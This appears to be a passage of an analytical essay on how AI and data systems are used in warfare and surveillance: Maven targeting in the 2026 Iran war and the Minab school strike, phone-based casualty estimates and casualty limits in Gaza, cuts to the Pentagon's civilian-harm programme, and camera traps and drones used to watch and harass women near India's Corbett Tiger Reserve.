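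The project continued without Google and grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described what the system did in Iran. According to his account, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated plans of attack, including which munitions to use. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was one component, but Defense One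 (2026) cautions that press accounts of a "Claude-based system" misdescribe Claude's role within the larger platform.

In the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The total had passed 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. Both totals count targets that American forces struck with some help from Maven, but they do not show how many the software proposed.

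Maven's use in strike planning is well documented, since the Pentagon's AI chief described it in public. Whether this is repurposing depends on whose statement of purpose counts. In its working paper, the US government praised automated target identification as well as better awareness of civilians, so it never presented the technology as purely protective. Google did state a limit, but could not enforce it after leaving the project.

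### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm in war, has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same figures. In April, the county prosecutor revised an earlier Iranian figure of 168 to 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old foetus. Defense One reported 175 in March. The later counts agree closely, and the earlier, higher ones are probably less reliable.

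As of June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The UN mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late November, so the public account of the causes comes from journalists citing unnamed sources.

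Those sources mostly describe a failure of record-keeping. The school had once been part of the military compound. Satellite images show that it had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth in 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but that the note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems did not communicate with one another. A preliminary military inquiry reportedly traced the error to an outdated target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a legal analysis on Just Security.

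Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had also ignored more recent, repeated calls to re-verify old intelligence, even though the target-development platform itself contained alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this is accurate, the software had a working protective feature and people overrode it.

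Bloomberg's investigation comes closest to attributing a role to AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays its findings, which came from people involved in the internal review. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. The sources said that some Central Command personnel trusted those recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

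Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike. Semafor notes that people who checked the site against old records were unlikely to question its military status unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones. Military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

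Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that "human error" cannot be neatly separated from systems that shape how people process intelligence. The objection is fair, because a software recommendation can make an outdated record look recently checked. Still, nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether a model analysed images of the school or Maven just passed on an old label, or whether Claude was involved. Planners working by hand from the same record might have chosen the same building. There is a credible report that Maven recommended the site, but no public evidence that AI chose the target independently.

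### Testing for protected sites

One explanation for such failures is that militaries test whether software finds targets but not whether it recognises what they must not attack. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* makes this argument about the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems that mark people and objects protected by the Geneva Conventions. It says that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It says more cautiously that the emblems "appear to be absent" from training data, or that the models treat them as background, and it offers no test results.

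The missing requirement is therefore better supported than the effect on the models, which is an inference. The article also suggests that algorithms trained on car bombs may have contributed to strikes in Kabul in 2021 and Lebanon in 2023, though it says no outsider can know how the attackers selected those targets. Both strikes killed civilians whom observers had watched loading water jugs.

Other evidence supports the claim without proving it. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm in AI tools, and so do not get them. The public accuracy figures are for objects in general. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and fewer than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 percent. These figures are old and may no longer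 describe the system. Even a current overall score would be a poor measure of how well it recognizes ambulances, because a model could miss every one of them and still score well if ambulances were rare in the test.

The 2018 working paper describes one counterexample, a remotely operated gun mount with programmable no-fire zones. In a more recent one, a Pentagon report says that its civilian-protection centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. The report credits this layer and an AI assistant with cutting the time to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation is not necessarily accurate. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links Palantir's recent emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington.

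*A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a pass-or-fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to certify that someone had validated the system for local civilian conditions. The test seems easy to run and worth having, but it would have done little for Minab, because the Geneva emblems do not mark schools and the reported error was in a database. A check on the age of the underlying intelligence, which planners could not dismiss without a fresh look at the site, would have been more relevant there.

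### Precise weapons and more strikes

Defenders of these systems reply that precision has already spared civilians. The American working paper gives the example of the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons can also carry less explosive. The paper describes a missile then in development that would deliver a 10-pound warhead to within a metre of its target. It adds that commanders have their own reasons to avoid indiscriminate force, which wastes resources and destroys infrastructure that will later need rebuilding.

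This is a strong argument about guidance, which determines whether a weapon hits the chosen point. It is much weaker as an argument about choosing the point. A missile that lands exactly where planners aimed it will destroy a school if they aimed at one. Total civilian harm also depends on how often an army attacks:

total harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

If Maven lets an army strike ten times as many targets in a day, average harm per strike has to fall by 90 percent to keep the daily total from rising. A faster campaign could offset a higher daily total by ending the war sooner. That had not happened in Iran by late November, although Central Command's chief had reportedly warned by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

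*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars data to compare the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities"; strikes there had previously had to meet a near-certainty standard. The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, but it does not support the claim that Maven prevented any.

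Figures that Shoker and Dorsey cite against AI targeting also give some support to the case for it. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the 2026 war, or about 42 a day. The opening campaign in Iraq in 2003 reportedly killed an average of 300 civilians a day, when the American military had nothing like Maven. The wars differed too much for this to be a test, especially since the Iraq campaign included a ground invasion. A proper comparison would require the Pentagon to say which strikes used AI, which it rarely does. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* urges Congress to require disclosure whenever a targeting algorithm plays a part in an incident of civilian harm, even if it only supported a human decision.

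## Civilian-harm estimates used to authorise strikes

Even a correctly identified fighter may be at home with his children, so planners also have to estimate who else a strike would kill. A commander may call off the attack if the estimate is too high, but may also use the estimate to authorise it. In October 2023 the Israeli military began to let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. It often used phone signals across the surrounding neighbourhood to estimate how many civilians were in danger.

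### Precautions and proportionality

The law of war protects civilians near a target in two stages. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, first requires attackers to take precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and take all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If they still expect some harm, they must apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

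Suppose an army can bomb an arms store at noon, with ten workers nearby, or at midnight, with nobody there. If waiting is feasible, the army has to wait, even if the store is so important that ten deaths would not be excessive. Proportionality can justify only harm that the army could not avoid through feasible precautions.

Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol. Both accept a duty to take feasible precautions, but Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* notes that their definitions omit the word "all" and the duty of constant care. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards both elements as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the protocol.

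The treaty gives no number at which harm becomes excessive. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded in good faith from the information available at the time. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) raises the question of whether the rule is double-edged, because it lets planners factor civilian deaths into an attack as "collateral damage". A commander cannot apply the rule, and so cannot plan an attack lawfully, without at least a rough estimate of how many civilians the attack will harm.

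### Casualty limits

During the Vietnam and Cold War era, the American military developed formal methods for estimating civilian harm. These methods dealt mainly with infrastructure at first and later with deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, planners used software nicknamed "Bugsplat" to predict harm from imagery and other data. They also used a table that estimated how many people were likely to be in an area. These models often left out secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of an attack.

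Once planners had estimates, they could set limits. A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the highest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in one strike without a superior's approval. If E is the estimate and N is the cut-off, the rule is:

- E ≤ N: the commander may decide.
- E > N: the decision goes to a superior.

The cut-off determines who can approve a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful. With a cut-off of 20, a commander could approve a strike expected to kill three civilians, but the strike would still be unlawful if the target were trivial or if the army could easily have waited for the civilians to leave.

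The United States introduced these values in 2011, though similar limits seem to be older. Planners reportedly used a threshold of 30 expected deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Awl's *The Art and Commerce of Killing Just Enough People* quotes an interview in which the architect Eyal Weizman said that Marc Garlasco had to keep civilian deaths to 29 per bombing mission. Garlasco was a Pentagon targeting specialist who became a human-rights investigator in 2003, according to Weizman's *Forensic architecture*. That limit of 29 fits a rule that sent any strike expected to kill 30 or more people to a higher authority.

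In the later campaign against Islamic State, the cut-off varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. Sometimes it was zero, so any expected civilian death required senior approval. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine, calling them ineffective.

### The Israeli evacuation monitor

On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. The military monitored their departure through over a million mobile phones. According to Human Rights Watch, screens at the southern command headquarters showed a map of Gaza with each area coloured by how much of its population had left, and with hospitals, mosques and shelters labelled. Officers told journalists that the information helped determine what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use.

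Such a map can protect people by showing where they still are. Since officers described its role in planning attacks so openly, the military may have intended both uses from the start. The more consequential step was to apply a figure for a whole neighbourhood to a single house. The fullest account of this comes from Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Seventeen of them described the method:

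1. The military divided Gaza into 620 blocks, most of them the size of a few city blocks.
2. It estimated the number of working phones in each block from the signals that cell towers received.
3. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of residents remained.
4. It assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its block.

In simplified form:

people in a building = prewar residents × (phone use now ÷ phone use before the war)

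Just Security gives the example of a building that normally housed ten people. If half of the neighbourhood has evacuated, the estimate is that 10 × 0.5 = 5 people are inside.

That figure is sensible for an average building, but people in a war do not spread out evenly. Suppose a block has 100 such buildings, where 1,000 people lived and 500 remain. If those 500 have gathered in ten buildings, each holds 50 people and the other 90 are empty. The method still estimates five people in each building, which adds up to the correct total for the block but is wrong for every building. Under a limit of 20, an officer could approve a strike on any of the ten crowded buildings, even though it might kill 50 people.

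These errors would not cancel out over many strikes. An army that attacks fighters when they are at home will hit occupied buildings far more often than empty ones, so it will underestimate deaths more often than it overestimates them.

The method also undercounts people whose phones have stopped working. If half of the residents have stayed but only one in five of their phones works, phone use falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of its prewar level. For a building that housed ten people before the war, the estimate is then one person, when five remain. If the whole network fails, the estimate is zero. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network, so this error was predictable.

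The population figures may also have been out of date. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found military data online whose figures for each of the 620 blocks matched a census from ten years earlier. It could not confirm exactly how the military used the data. More than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census, according to Just Security, which also notes that young children and many elderly or disabled people do not carry phones. Because people who cannot easily walk are more likely to stay behind, an estimate based on phone movements could undercount those who remain.

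Even a good estimate could be hours old by the time of the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. Intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him seven hours before the strike. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

The worst case that Kingsley describes combined several of these failures. On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a street on the edge of Gaza City, aiming at what the military said was a tunnel, and hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but dozens of relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were inside. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the model would have estimated that only a handful of people remained. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier. Two surviving brothers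 counted at least 42 dead.

The military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model, so its estimate for the house is unknown. But the formula could not have produced a figure above 16 unless phone use in the area had risen above its prewar level, so the estimate would have been below 20 even if nobody had left the neighbourhood.

### Twenty civilians per strike

Israeli military protocols set four levels of risk to civilians. Level Zero allows no risk, and Levels One, Two and Three allow up to five, ten and 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but rarely ten or more.

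At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, the military leadership made Level Three the standard. The order let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters, including when they were at home with relatives and neighbours. When targeting a few Hamas leaders, senior commanders approved strikes they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to a combined 500 civilians a day. Military officials described the limit as a precaution that would restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that officers might have read it as a quota they had to reach. The leadership removed the daily limit on 10 October, which left officers free to approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

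The rules became stricter after the first month. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer, so the rules remained looser than before the war.

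According to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces had consistently followed the law. In a statement to the New York Times, it called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels, and militants' efforts to hide among civilians.

The evidence for the limits is strong by the standards of credible news reporting. The newspaper checked the orders with officers familiar with them, and the military accepted that the rules had changed. The limits' effect on deaths is harder to isolate because the orders also widened the range of targets. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its highest count for any comparable period elsewhere in its previous decade of work.

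### How a limit becomes a permission

A casualty limit is meant to restrain officers by making them ask a superior before any strike whose expected civilian casualties exceed it. Officers who expect five casualties and have a limit of 20 already have the authority to attack. They still have a legal duty to take precautions, but the procedure gives them no reason to stop for another check, which would take time and might reveal more civilians.

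The Israeli military had better ways to check for civilians near a target in Gaza. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tried to trace the phones of everyone known to live in a building, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the New York Times that officers often lacked the time or resources for these checks, especially with low-ranking targets. The military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and automated systems, including the Lavender database, helped it find many more.

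Two attacks on the same man show how precautions changed. In 2014, Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander, at his home. Officers telephoned warnings to two neighbours, then dropped a small projectile on the roof as a final warning, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, Israel bombed a house he was visiting without warning. According to his brother, the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The military had made roof warnings optional on 7 October, and officers said they rarely used them after that.

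Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and displace a commander's own judgement. She treats the American cut-off values as an earlier example of this reduction. One likely mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A commander who is shown an estimate of 5 beside a limit of 20 may start from the idea that the strike is well within the limit, which would make new signs of civilians less likely to change the commander's mind.

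Dorsey accepts that such systems can also help protect civilians. Her argument about the risks is plausible, but she offers no experiment comparing commanders who have a numerical limit with those who do not. The Gaza evidence cannot settle the matter either, because officers were also under intense pressure to find targets, and five senior officers described a mood of attacking without restraint. Officers might have skipped the same checks even without a numerical limit.

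Weizman's *665* (2012), a collection of excerpts from his book *The Least of All Possible Evils*, examines the argument that a smaller harm is justified because it prevents a greater one. He objects that people who reason this way compare options without questioning who chose them or what the calculation includes. Applied to casualty limits, his criticism is that people should ask why the army needs to bomb a low-ranking fighter at home, instead of arguing over whether the limit should be 20 or 10. In the interview quoted by The Awl, he compared armies and humanitarian organisations to traders haggling over a price in the same market.

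He also argues that the laws of war authorise some violence and forbid the rest, and that armies keep expanding what is allowed. His main case is Israel's attack on Gaza in the winter of 2008–9, in which he says military lawyers were more involved than ever before. He asks whether their interpretations of the law enabled the destruction. Daniel Reisner, a former chief international lawyer for the Israeli military, had said that he allowed what was clearly legal, forbade what was clearly illegal and did not stop at the grey zone in between.

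Reisner's account supports the claim that lawyers helped widen what the military could do, but it does not show that an army with no lawyers or limits would have killed fewer people. The events of 2023 fit Weizman's description of an elastic threshold, since the leadership raised the standard limit to 20 within hours and left the rest of the procedure in place. But because there was a set limit, the leadership could also tighten it in November. A number has an advantage over the word "excessive" because a superior or an investigator can see when it changes.

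### Checking estimates against deaths

Defenders of the Israeli method can reply that a rough estimate is better than none. Just Security expects the military to argue that it had no feasible way to get better information early in the war, and accepts that this may be true in some, perhaps many, cases. Statistics can also outperform traditional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the number at 1,400, and German records later showed that the actual number was 245.

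The comparison also shows the weakness of the Israeli method. The Allies wanted a national total, and their statistics gave them one. An officer deciding whether to bomb a house needs to know who is in it, which he cannot learn from even a perfect total for the neighbourhood. The phone map would be much more useful for showing where people are leaving, or where a ground force should expect to meet them.

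Just Security also suggests that the military could have got better information. Gaza is about 25 miles long, and drones covered all of it around the clock. The article says the military could observe any building within minutes. That may overstate what was possible for hundreds of targets at once, since analysts have to study the video. However, the military chose how many targets to attack each day and could have delayed attacks that were not urgent. If it was short of analysts because it had sped up its attacks, the shortage is a poor excuse for skipping a check.

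The article's main proposal is to compare each estimate with the number of people the strike actually killed. In a hypothetical review of 100 strikes:

- The model predicted five civilian deaths per strike, or 500 in total.
- Investigators count 1,500 deaths, three times as many.
- Planners multiply future estimates by three, so a strike with a raw estimate of eight becomes one with an estimate of 24.
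- Under a limit of 20, that strike now needs a superior's approval.

With enough cases, analysts could calculate separate corrections for different weapons, building types and terrain. These would reduce the average error but could not show which of two similar houses was full of displaced relatives. Just Security therefore also recommends that militaries check the estimate with drones or other intelligence before a strike. Counting the dead is also difficult, and most of the victims in the Malaka house never entered the official records because their bodies remained under the rubble.

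The Israeli military had little chance of making such corrections. Eleven officers told the New York Times that it rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly inaccurate assessments. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, the military did little or nothing about the problem for at least several weeks.

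### The American civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had started to build a system for these checks. In August 2021 an American strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, including seven children. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. According to Just Security, the plan set out more than 100 actions over four years and required military commands to take on staff to assess civilian harm and study the civilian environment. A central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, followed in 2023.

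About 200 people worked on the programme, according to ProPublica. Before an operation, they mapped where civilians lived and moved, and updated the no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. Afterwards, they assessed reports of deaths and put the lessons into training. Wes Bryant, then the centre's chief of harm assessments, recorded that the head of Joint Special Operations Command ordered detailed reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and used the findings to require changes.

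Critics replied that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who needed to act quickly. The delay from extra review does matter when a target is about to escape. The objection is much weaker for fixed buildings in a campaign that planners have months to prepare, because staff can then make the best use of checks on old records. Former personnel told ProPublica that this work would have started months before the war in Iran and the Minab school strike.

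By then, most of the staff had gone. In March 2025, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the programme's offices. In June 2025, *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* reported that the Army had folded the centre into its other policy offices. One Army official called this streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining".

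Former personnel estimate that about 90 percent of the programme was eliminated. Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, cut its team from ten people to one, though it later refilled a handful of posts for the war. According to an internal report obtained by Turse (2026) and cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

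The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told Congress that it had kept its civilian-harm policies and was still operating the centre. That can be true despite the cuts, because officials cannot formally close the centre without Congress's approval. The department's inspector general found in 2026 that the cuts had left it unable to protect civilians adequately. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial reversal of the cuts.

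Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths, but nobody can say by how much. The centre had existed for only about two years when the cuts began. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The number of strikes also rose that year, so the effect of losing the staff can't be determined from the total.

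While the cuts were removing most of its staff, the centre developed the civilian layer for Maven and the AI assistant that the Pentagon credits with faster checks. But it scrapped its database of civilian-harm records, which reviewers could have used to test whether estimates were accurate. Two defence officials told Turse that superiors prevent the remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as Minab. Planners may therefore get information about civilians faster than before but have far fewer people to tell them when it is wrong.

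## Wildlife cameras and drones used to watch people

Conservationists install cameras to photograph animals, but the cameras also record where people are, mostly by accident. The social scientist Trishant Simlai found that forest staff around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India had flown drones at women who were legally gathering firewood. Staff had also shared a wildlife camera's picture of a woman relieving herself.

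### Why the cameras record people

A camera trap has a motion sensor and takes a picture whenever an animal or a person passes. Researchers leave it beside a trail, often for months, then collect the memory card. Newer models send each picture over the phone network. The pictures help researchers count animals they rarely see in person and tell individual tigers apart by their stripes. Drones let them count animals from the air and watch for forest fires.

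Camera traps can photograph people because people often use the same paths as wildlife and also trigger the sensor. For *Human Bycatch* (2018), Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams surveyed 235 researchers about their latest camera-trap projects, which covered 65 countries. About 90 percent had photographed at least one person, although 92 percent had not set out to. The title compares these pictures to bycatch, the unwanted species caught in fishing nets. Half of the researchers had pictures of something they judged illegal, and a third had pictures of something private.

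About 44 percent of the researchers had used images of people doing something illegal, for example in managing a reserve or enforcing its rules, although only 8 percent of projects had meant to photograph people at all. About a quarter had decided beforehand what to do with such pictures. The survey went to 973 addresses, and roughly three-quarters of the people contacted did not complete it. Those who did may have had more experience of the problem. But the survey also left out rangers and others who use cameras without publishing research, and Sandbrook and colleagues thought this group probably photographed people on purpose more often.

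### MegaDetector

Many camera-trap pictures are empty, and somebody has to sort them. MegaDetector, a free AI model, draws a box around each animal, person or vehicle it finds and gives the box a confidence score, but it does not identify species. An ordinary laptop can use it to process 30,000 to 50,000 images a day. Its developers released it in 2018 and added a preliminary class for humans in May 2019. According to its user guide, pictures of people are "noise" for many projects, or at least need separate handling.

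If p(x) is the model's confidence that picture x contains a person, and t is the threshold, the user can do opposite things when p(x) ≥ t:

- Protect privacy: delete or blur the picture.
- Enforce rules: send the picture to a ranger.

Programmers have built software that hides people in camera-trap pictures and software that can send alerts about them. *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification* (Fennell, Beirne and Burton, 2022) describes a program that blurs everything inside the boxes that MegaDetector labels as human. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, which emails an alert when a camera photographs something on a watch-list. Trap Tracker RT can also use MegaDetector, and a box labelled as a person can trigger an alert. In bench tests, alerts went out about six seconds after a picture finished uploading.

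Fergus acknowledges that a system that alerts rangers to a poacher may also alert them to a resident collecting firewood. In a hypothetical reserve, 1,000 people walk past the cameras in a week, and five of them are poachers. A detector that finds 95 percent of people raises 950 alerts, of which about five concern poachers. The detector makes few mistakes at its task of finding people, but more than 99 percent of its alerts concern people who were not poaching. Rangers could reduce that share by limiting alerts to nighttime or to areas closed to the public, but otherwise they have to judge people by how they look.

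### The Corbett study

Simlai did his fieldwork around Corbett from October 2018 to December 2019 and interviewed 270 local people, including many women. He drew on this fieldwork for his doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the Panoptic Gaze*, and published the findings about women in *The Gendered Forest* (2024) with Chris Sandbrook and other co-authors.

The women may legally gather firewood, grass and other products in parts of the forest. Many also go there to get away from violence and drinking at home. They talk freely, smoke, and sing songs they may not sing in the village outside ceremonies.

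According to passages of the study quoted by Down To Earth, operators deliberately flew drones near and above women from the Van Gujjar pastoralist community who were carrying firewood and grass home on their heads. The women dropped their loads and ran for cover. *Negotiating The Gaze* (Simlai, 2019), an earlier report from the field, describes a woman who fell and hurt herself while trying to hide from a drone.

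Mongabay India (2023) reported that the drone teams asked the headman's permission before flying over villages of mostly privileged groups, and took his advice on where to fly, but arrived unannounced in marginalised villages. There they sometimes falsely claimed that the drones could recognise faces and were linked to people's identity cards. Some forest staff told Simlai that the purpose was to create an "atmosphere of terror".

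The photograph dates from 2017, before the fieldwork began. Forest staff had discreetly placed a camera on the edge of the reserve to monitor tigers and elephants, in an area where people from a nearby village without toilets went to relieve themselves. It photographed an autistic woman who was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. A forest guard and some forest watchers, who are temporary staff, shared the pictures in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. People from her village set camera traps on fire.

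Women also changed how they used the forest. They sing and talk loudly there partly to warn tigers and elephants that they are coming, but they fell silent when they saw a camera. One said cameras made her feel she was stealing, even when picking up dead wood. Others avoided the cameras by going deeper into thick vegetation, where they were more likely to run into elephants.

Many local men liked the cameras because women came home sooner, and some men regularly asked to see pictures of their wives. Mongabay (2024) describes a woman who ran to a nearby camera whenever her drunken husband attacked her, so that it would record the violence.

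### What the interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to find out what people fear and how they respond. Many women told Simlai that they stop singing near cameras, and they know their own behavior best. He also saw some events himself, including how the drone teams dealt with different villages. The remarks by forest staff are especially strong evidence, because employees had little to gain by telling a researcher that they meant to frighten people.

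The study cannot show how common the abuses were, because it covers one reserve and does not count drone flights or how many of them targeted women. It also cannot show that cameras caused any animal attack. The University of Cambridge said in its statement that quieter singing raises the risk of surprising a tiger, and that a tiger had since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed, but it gave no evidence that a camera contributed to her death. Researchers would have to compare attacks before and after the cameras went up, in places with and without them, to measure the effect.

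The reserve's field director, Saket Badola, called the allegations "absurd". According to The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*, he said that staff used drones mainly for rescues and for tracking animals near villages, and that villagers had made no such complaint since the cameras arrived in 2006. Officials nevertheless said they had set up an investigation. Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve, did not believe anyone had ever placed a camera to photograph people, but he said the images could always be misused and urged officials to look into the findings.

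The absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing happened. Villagers who burn cameras have objected to them, even if no one filed a complaint. Simlai told Mongabay India in 2025 that if a woman from a marginalised community complained, the forest department would first ask what she had been doing in the forest.

In the same interview, he said the department had tried to discredit him by alleging that he broke the terms of his research permit. He said the permit covered separate research on forest staff, and that he did not need one to interview villagers living outside the reserve. He also thought the press had sensationalised his work. Some headlines implied that the state had ordered people to spy on women, although he had never used the word "spy".

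The accounts of the drone flights and the photograph are therefore credible, but officials dispute the claim of deliberate misuse. It is less certain how far the findings apply elsewhere. Jaime Paneque-Gálvez, a geographer at Mexico's National Autonomous University, told Science Media Centre Spain that the same could be expected in many other places (*Wildlife surveillance technology used to observe women without their consent*, 2024). Other researchers have told Simlai that it happens at their sites, but few have studied the people in the pictures.

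### Enforcement, misuse and the effect of being watched

Some of the harm at Corbett came from officials extending enforcement to people who had broken no conservation rule. In the clearest case, they flew drones at women who had a legal right to gather firewood. Officials also reported a couple to the police after a camera photographed them together. Simlai watched a forest officer look at a picture of two men from a marginalised community and call them criminals because of their clothes, even though staff told him the department had hired the men to dig a canal.

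Men also misused images for their own ends, as the guard and watchers did in 2017 when they shared pictures that they had access to through their jobs but no official reason to share. Residents told Simlai that forest watchers and guards would warn them, "we are watching you through the cameras", a threat that worked whether or not a camera had recorded anything. Residents also said that staff sometimes extracted small bribes from poorer people or took part of what they had gathered.

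Finally, being watched was harmful even when nobody misused a picture. A woman who stops singing because she feels watched is in more danger from tigers, even if the camera is off or the staff delete every picture of her. This harm is a side effect of wildlife monitoring rather than a repurposing of it. It may also be the most widespread of the three harms, since it affects anyone who believes a camera is nearby.

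### Coercive conservation

Researchers had been studying armed and coercive conservation well before the Corbett findings. Sandbrook and colleagues cite Elizabeth Lunstrum's 2014 work on how surveillance supports tougher policing of protected areas against poaching, and a 2016 paper by Rosaleen Duffy on conservation that borrows intelligence-gathering methods from counter-insurgency. Reserves run this way rely partly on fear of arrest to enforce their rules. Managers can therefore see a camera that frightens people as a success, even if many of those who stay away had every right to be there.

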